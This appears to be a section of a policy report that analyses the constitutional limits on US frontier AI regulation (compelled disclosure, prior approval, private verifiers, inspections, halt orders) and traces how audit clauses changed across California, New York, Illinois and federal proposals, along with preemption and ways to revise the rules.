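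Developers' best argument against compelled reporting comes from two decisions by the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court considered a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content, even though the assessments would have gone to the state in confidence. Confidentiality therefore does not necessarily make a reporting requirement constitutional.

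Heron's developer could argue that California's AI law likewise makes it publish opinions on a disputed danger. The state would answer that testing whether Heron can break into networks concerns what a product can do, whereas both earlier laws concerned which lawful speech people should see. The AI law also lets the company choose its own thresholds. The state seems to have the better argument, but the two decisions do not settle the question because neither involved a hazardous capability.

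Published risk assessments are therefore more exposed to legal challenge than any other disclosure. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring the developer to publish facts and letting an independent reviewer publish the opinion. METR, for example, wanted to publish its view of Anthropic's research speed, so nobody had to compel it.

### Blocking a release

A rule that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint, which courts treat with great suspicion. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as publication. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export license before publishing an encryption program. A district court agreed that the program was speech. An appeals panel did too in 1999, but it limited its reasoning to source code, which people can read. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and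 the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A list of a trillion numbers does not obviously communicate anything to a reader. A model's answers are easier to defend as speech, since people use them to write and to learn. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, that a chatbot's output was speech.

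The challenge is most serious for open weights, because developers publish them and other researchers study them. Yet the earlier tests favored prior approval for open weights. Such approval might survive even if courts treated the weights as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film censorship system but described one that could be lawful. The censor would have to decide within a short fixed period and either approve the film or go to court, where it would have to prove its case and get a prompt ruling.

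Mark and Scher expect approval of models to be lawful under similar reasoning. They are much less confident that the government could lawfully classify AI research as secret, because it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A statute on open weights would be safest from legal challenge if it specified dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen, and barred the agency from considering opinions in a model's output. An open-ended delay would be the easiest part to challenge.

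### Private verifiers

Several federal proposals rely on private reviewers, which raises the question of how much public power a private body can hold. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most coal producers and miners set binding wages and hours for the rest. A developer could raise a similar objection if a private verifier, perhaps one that also worked for the developer's competitors, could keep Heron off the market.

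*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) offers legislators a good model for using private companies in regulation. The Federal Communications Commission uses a private company to help calculate what telephone carriers must pay into a fund for affordable service. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The company made projections and ran the program from day to day, but the commission set the policy, approved the figures and heard appeals.

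The FRONTIER Act fits this pattern, since its verifiers would make recommendations and only the Commerce Secretary could stop a model. The Illinois audit also fits, although state constitutions may impose further limits on state legislatures. A law that made a private verifier's refusal final would be much riskier. The agency should at least be able to reverse the refusal quickly and on its own judgment.

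Courts have not settled how far a private body can go in enforcing the law, even when an agency supervises it. In 2024 one appeals court held that a private horse-racing authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional, while two others had upheld the same statute. The Supreme Court told all three to reconsider after its 2025 decision.

### Inspections and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the employer refuses to let them in. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, and held that a hotel must have a chance to ask a neutral decision maker to review a demand for its guest records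 before it faces a penalty for refusing.

Frontier AI is regulated far less than hotels, so its developers could invoke both cases against unannounced inspections or the permanent government evaluators that the SAFE AI draft proposes. But officials can get a warrant for a regulatory inspection without evidence of a crime by showing that they chose the company under a neutral plan. Resident inspectors already work at nuclear plants, but those plants need a license to operate. Courts have not yet decided whether Congress could also require a license to train a model.

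Trade secrets create a separate problem because they are a form of property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could require a pesticide maker to submit data before selling its products, but might owe compensation if it disclosed secrets it had promised by statute to protect. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients.

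These cases make requirements to publish more legally vulnerable than requirements for confidential review. Heron's developer would have a strong objection to being forced to publish its training methods, but a much weaker one to showing them to an agency that must keep them secret. The decisions did not require Illinois to let developers redact the audit reports they send to state officials.

### Halt orders

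Due process normally entitles a company to notice, reasons and a chance to respond before the government takes its property, but emergencies are an exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop a mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The statute defined the danger, and the operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

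National security does not remove these rights altogether. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. Anthropic could have cited this decision in June to demand the Amazon report and any unclassified tests. It might have had few other arguments, since Congress exempted export controls from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. Constitutional challenges, and claims that officials clearly exceeded their powers, may still be possible.

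The government could answer that nobody has a property right to sell a dangerous model. Mark and Scher think an approval system poses negligible due process risk, but they advise legislators to specify when a developer is entitled to proceed. Due process matters more for a halt order, because the developer has customers and contracts to lose. Under FRONTIER's provisional order, Heron's developer could lose about 45 days of revenue, or $225 million, before it could bring an ordinary court challenge. A shorter first order, or a quick hearing like the one for mines, would be easier to defend. AEGIS mostly avoids the problem by requiring a court order first.

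### Does a list protect developers?

When a statute lists what officials may demand, a developer also knows what it can refuse. The table suggests how the limits above could apply in Heron's case.

| Degree | What officials could demand | What they could not demand |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Heron's test results and the facts of any incident | The developer's training methods |
| Submit to review | Access to the weights and logs, after a chance to object to a neutral official | Permission to pass what they learn to a competitor |
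| Obtain prior approval | A 30-day wait before the release of open weights | A longer wait without a court's consent, or changes to Heron's political answers |
| Obey a halt order | An immediate stop, with written reasons and the unclassified evidence | Secret promises about future models as the price of ending it |

The government could still use older powers to get around the list, because FRONTIER's limit on those powers covers only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's stated reason in June was use by foreign military intelligence, so a future secretary could give the same reason and argue that FRONTIER did not apply. The Center for American Progress proposes a better approach, requiring disclosure and judicial review whatever authority the government uses.

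A list would also do little about informal requests. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because officials asked, and a developer that wants federal contracts may keep agreeing to such requests whatever the statute allows. Congress could require agencies to publish every request to delay or limit a release, along with their reasons, within a few days. Disclosure would not stop the pressure, but it would let the public and competitors see it.

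The public would also benefit from these rules. An agency required to explain why it was stopping Fable would have had to find out whether other models could write the same exploit. It might then have decided not to stop Fable, or found that every model on the market posed the same problem.

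## Why the line between compulsory and voluntary moves

Published rules protect developers and the public only while legislators keep them in place, and legislators often change their minds about frontier AI. Between June 2024 and July 2026, lawmakers in Congress and three states proposed independent audits, weakened them, deleted them, and made one version compulsory in Illinois. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House another version of the audits.

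### The history of the audit clause

The strictest version came first. In June 2024 a California Assembly committee amended SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest AI models. *SB 1047* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a prior approval requirement under which, from 2028, a developer could not have used or released such a model without a certificate from a private auditor accredited by the state.

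The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required an annual audit from January 2026, but release did not depend on the result. An earlier version would have created a state division to accredit the auditors. CoinGeek reported that Anthropic objected to the division, and the version that passed in August included neither the division nor the certificate. The audit would still have been demanding, because the auditor also had to check whether developers took reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters. Heron's auditor could have asked whether it was reasonable to raise the cyber threshold in May.

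Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, after 165 companies and organizations registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended independent verification of developers' safety claims.

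The committee followed that advice on July 16, 2025, when it added an audit requirement to SB 53, Wiener's second attempt. The audit would have checked only whether a developer followed its own safety protocol and would not have started until 2030. The committee's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the delay would give a young auditing industry time to grow.

The clause was gone by September 5. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists the deletion among several changes meant "to address opposition concerns". The San Francisco Public Press reports that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in the talks. Wiener's staff said they could not answer questions about who made which edit.

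*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit clause, after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. In Illinois, the trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress argued that a bill's audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI still endorsed the bill, which kept the requirement.

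| Date | Proposal | What the auditor would check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | SB 1047, committee version | Compliance with the bill, before use or release | 2028 |
| August 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | Compliance with the bill, including reasonable care | 2026 |
| July 2025 | SB 53, committee version | Compliance with the developer's own protocol | 2030 |
| September 2025 | SB 53, as passed | No audit | None |
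| March 2026 | RAISE Act, final version | No audit | None |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the developer's own framework and with disclosure rules | 2028 |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | The same, plus the adequacy of the largest developers' safeguards | After enactment |
| September 2026 | White House accord | The company's internal controls | Auditor hired by the end of 2026 |

Illinois took its list of what an audit report must contain largely from the vetoed SB 1047, including the lead auditor's signature and the assessment of whether senior staff have enough authority. Long passages of the two read alike, but the Illinois audit is much weaker. It measures developers mainly against their own promises, while SB 1047 would have measured them against a legal duty of care. It also gives officials no right to an unredacted copy of the report, which SB 1047 would have let the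 attorney general see.

California has since prepared for audits without requiring them of frontier developers. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary system of independent verification organizations, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. He also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. If the legislature later makes audits compulsory, opponents will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do them.

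### Incidents and bargaining

New AI capabilities changed several policy positions in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Trahan decided to support a federal bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April. The White House set up a testing program after months of dismissing national security risks from AI.

The Hugging Face breach had a similar effect on OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 the company asked California to extend the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to strengthen their security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

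But the breach can't explain the Illinois audit law, which the governor signed on July 6, three days before the attack began. Earlier events may have helped the bill pass, but so did two leading developers' support for it.

Bargaining can also determine in advance whether a law will apply to an incident. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to report a loss of control that caused death, injury or damage to money or property rights. The September amendments removed damage to money or property rights from that list. The final wording did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but the July wording would have if Hugging Face's costs of investigating and repairing the intrusion counted as damage.

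The same round of amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. It also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies send their assessments of internal use to the state in confidence instead of publishing them. Wiener later told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill "that is meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". That suggests the audit was among the provisions given up to get the governor's signature, though nobody involved has confirmed it.

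Large developers sometimes want more regulation for commercial reasons. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could burden smaller competitors, creating a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made much the same point in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules and warned that early-stage teams often could not absorb the costs. Kimura's concern is reasonable but limited for now, because SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It would matter much more if California lowered that threshold. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be needed, whatever OpenAI's motives.

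### Voluntary practice becomes law

The Office of Sen. Scott Wiener said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" on safety testing and protocols. Existing practice makes a rule easier to pass because a company can hardly call a duty impossible if it already performs it. The White House accord could make audits easier to require in the same way. If all six signatories have hired outside auditors by January, trade groups will find it harder to tell the next state legislature that audits are premature.

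Legislators who copy existing practice may also copy its weaknesses. For example, a statute based on the accord might still let each company write the standards its auditor checks it against.

Companies can also offer a voluntary commitment as a substitute for a legal duty. In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. This would have spared companies some duplicate paperwork, but it would also have made California's law depend on documents that the state did not write and could not enforce.

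### Does a binding promise become a vaguer one?

A law that makes companies keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less. If Heron's framework requires filters that stop 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, releasing a model whose filters stop only 97% breaks the law. If the framework required only "effective filters", Heron could release the same model with little legal risk. An annual compliance audit adds to the incentive to be vague, since an auditor can't find a deviation from a promise that specifies nothing definite.

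Some frameworks fit this prediction. The NYU Stern Center quotes a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which does not oblige a company to do anything. Bullock points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, although its founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could threaten human existence.

The best-known allegation that a company broke SB 53 also depended on unclear wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its framework required for such a model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify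 it in the safety report released with the model. A promise doesn't restrict a release much if the company can settle what the promise means on the day it releases the model.

None of this proves that the law made frameworks vaguer. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. But OpenAI added its exception for competitors' releases in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, but gave competition as the reason. A better test would be to count the checkable promises in each framework before and after September 2025, and compare companies SB 53 covers with those it doesn't.

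To prevent vagueness, SB 1047 required a developer's protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The Great American AI Act draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks. Either rule would make it harder to replace a numerical requirement with a vague description, although a company could still choose a number that is easy to meet.

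No enforcement action under SB 53 is publicly known. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach relies on general state laws instead. The state calls the company's safety promises deceptive and is asking a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

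A company's safety promises can therefore expose it to much more than SB 53's $1 million fine, which gives it more reason to keep them vague. The suit could also move the line without a new statute. If the judge ordered OpenAI to improve the isolation of its test environments, that would become compulsory for one company, even though the legislature had left it to developers.

### Who gets to draw the line

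States have drawn most of the line so far, but Congress can pass a law that overrides theirs, which is called preemption. The federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter duties, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Suppose a federal law required an annual audit of Heron's developer and Illinois also required an outside test before each release. The developer would have to comply with both if the federal law set a floor, but could ignore the Illinois test if it set a ceiling.

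Supporters of preempting state AI laws failed twice in 2025. In the summer, Congress considered a moratorium that Bullock describes as replacing those laws with "essentially nothing". In November, supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

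President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, and this one did not stop the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois went further in July.

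The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In return, it offered the states' supporters federal disclosure rules and licensed private reviewers.

Bullock expects courts to read that phrase according to a law's effect rather than its name. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already regulated. A state ban on selling untested AI models would similarly amount to a testing requirement, and the draft's definition of development includes evaluation before release. Bullock thinks the draft would also have overridden parts of AI laws in Texas and Colorado that have little to do with catastrophes. He called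 the draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

The draft's successor, FRONTIER, originally barred states from adding new duties. Trahan's November revision would remove that ban, so in five months the proposal went from setting the maximum requirements to setting the minimum.

The case for a federal ceiling on state rules is strongest when states impose conflicting duties. But California, New York and Illinois mostly copied one another, so complying with all three costs a developer little more than complying with the strictest. Bullock makes a better argument for federal law, that only the federal government has the staff and legal powers to run a complex review system. Even so, it could run one without banning stricter state rules.

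Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that state legislatures can usually amend their laws within a year or so, while Congress can take years even when its members broadly agree. A federal ceiling would therefore be more likely than a federal floor to preserve a mistake. If Congress wants a ceiling, it should displace each state duty only when an equivalent federal duty takes effect. Otherwise a developer could escape the Illinois audit in January 2028 while a federal agency was still writing audit rules.

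### Ways to change the list lawfully

Legislators expected to revise these laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and argues that it should not be "the final chapter".

| Method | How fast it can act | Who could capture it | Can it shrink the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review of definitions (California) | About a year after a recommendation, if the legislature agrees | Whoever can bargain with the governor and legislative leaders | Yes, by narrowing who is covered |
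| Agency rulemaking | Usually several months to two years | The companies that know most about the subject, or a president or governor who controls the agency | Yes, within limits set by statute |
| EU delegated acts | Drafting time, then three to six months for objections | Companies and governments that lobby the Commission | It can raise thresholds but not repeal duties |
| EU code updates | Months, with no vote in Parliament | Signatories, which can threaten to leave | Yes |
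| Sunset clause | On a fixed date | Anyone able to block renewal | Yes, automatically |
| Fixed outcome, methods left to licensed verifiers | Weeks | Developers, if they choose and pay the verifier | Yes, and possibly without public notice |

California's method for updating its compute threshold is the weakest of the three its legislators considered. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the thresholds every year by regulation, with the approval of a nine-member board that included one member from the AI industry. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power. The final law provides only for recommendations to the legislature. If legislators passed the first recommendation in September 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then the threshold could be badly out of date, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models already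 fall below it.

Rulemaking is more flexible because an agency can change details without a new statute. New York's office has some of this power, but Bullock notes that the Illinois law grants none explicitly, so the meaning of "generally accepted auditing standards" will depend on auditors and courts. Agencies can also loosen rules, as the NRC proposed to do for nuclear operators in 2026. Regulatory capture is a particular danger in frontier AI because so few people understand the technology. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. The same few experts may end up writing, following and enforcing the rules, though these job changes don't show bias.

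The European Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models below the threshold that it may need to designate. These powers determine which models the law covers. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to make outside audits compulsory for all of those models. Updating the code of practice is easier, but a company can refuse to sign a stricter code.

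A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. It can remove duties that turn out to be pointless, but a deadlocked legislature can also let a useful duty lapse. The Great American draft put the time limit on preemption instead, so states would have regained their powers after three years if Congress did nothing. That is a safer use of a sunset clause because deadlock would restore oversight.

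FRONTIER would set the outcome in the statute and let licensed verifiers decide how to test for it. A verifier could add a new test for Heron within weeks of an incident elsewhere. It could also quietly start accepting filters that stop 97% of dangerous requests instead of 99%, which would relax the rule for all its clients without a vote. To prevent this, the law could require verifiers to publish changes to their methods and get the agency's consent before weakening a test.

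A legislature could let an agency issue emergency rules quickly but make them temporary. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, for example, the agency could require outside review of test environments within 30 days. The requirement would expire after a year unless the agency had completed an ordinary rulemaking, with public evidence and a chance for developers to object. The agency would have to follow the same public procedure to remove a permanent duty, so nobody could delete a clause anonymously within a week.
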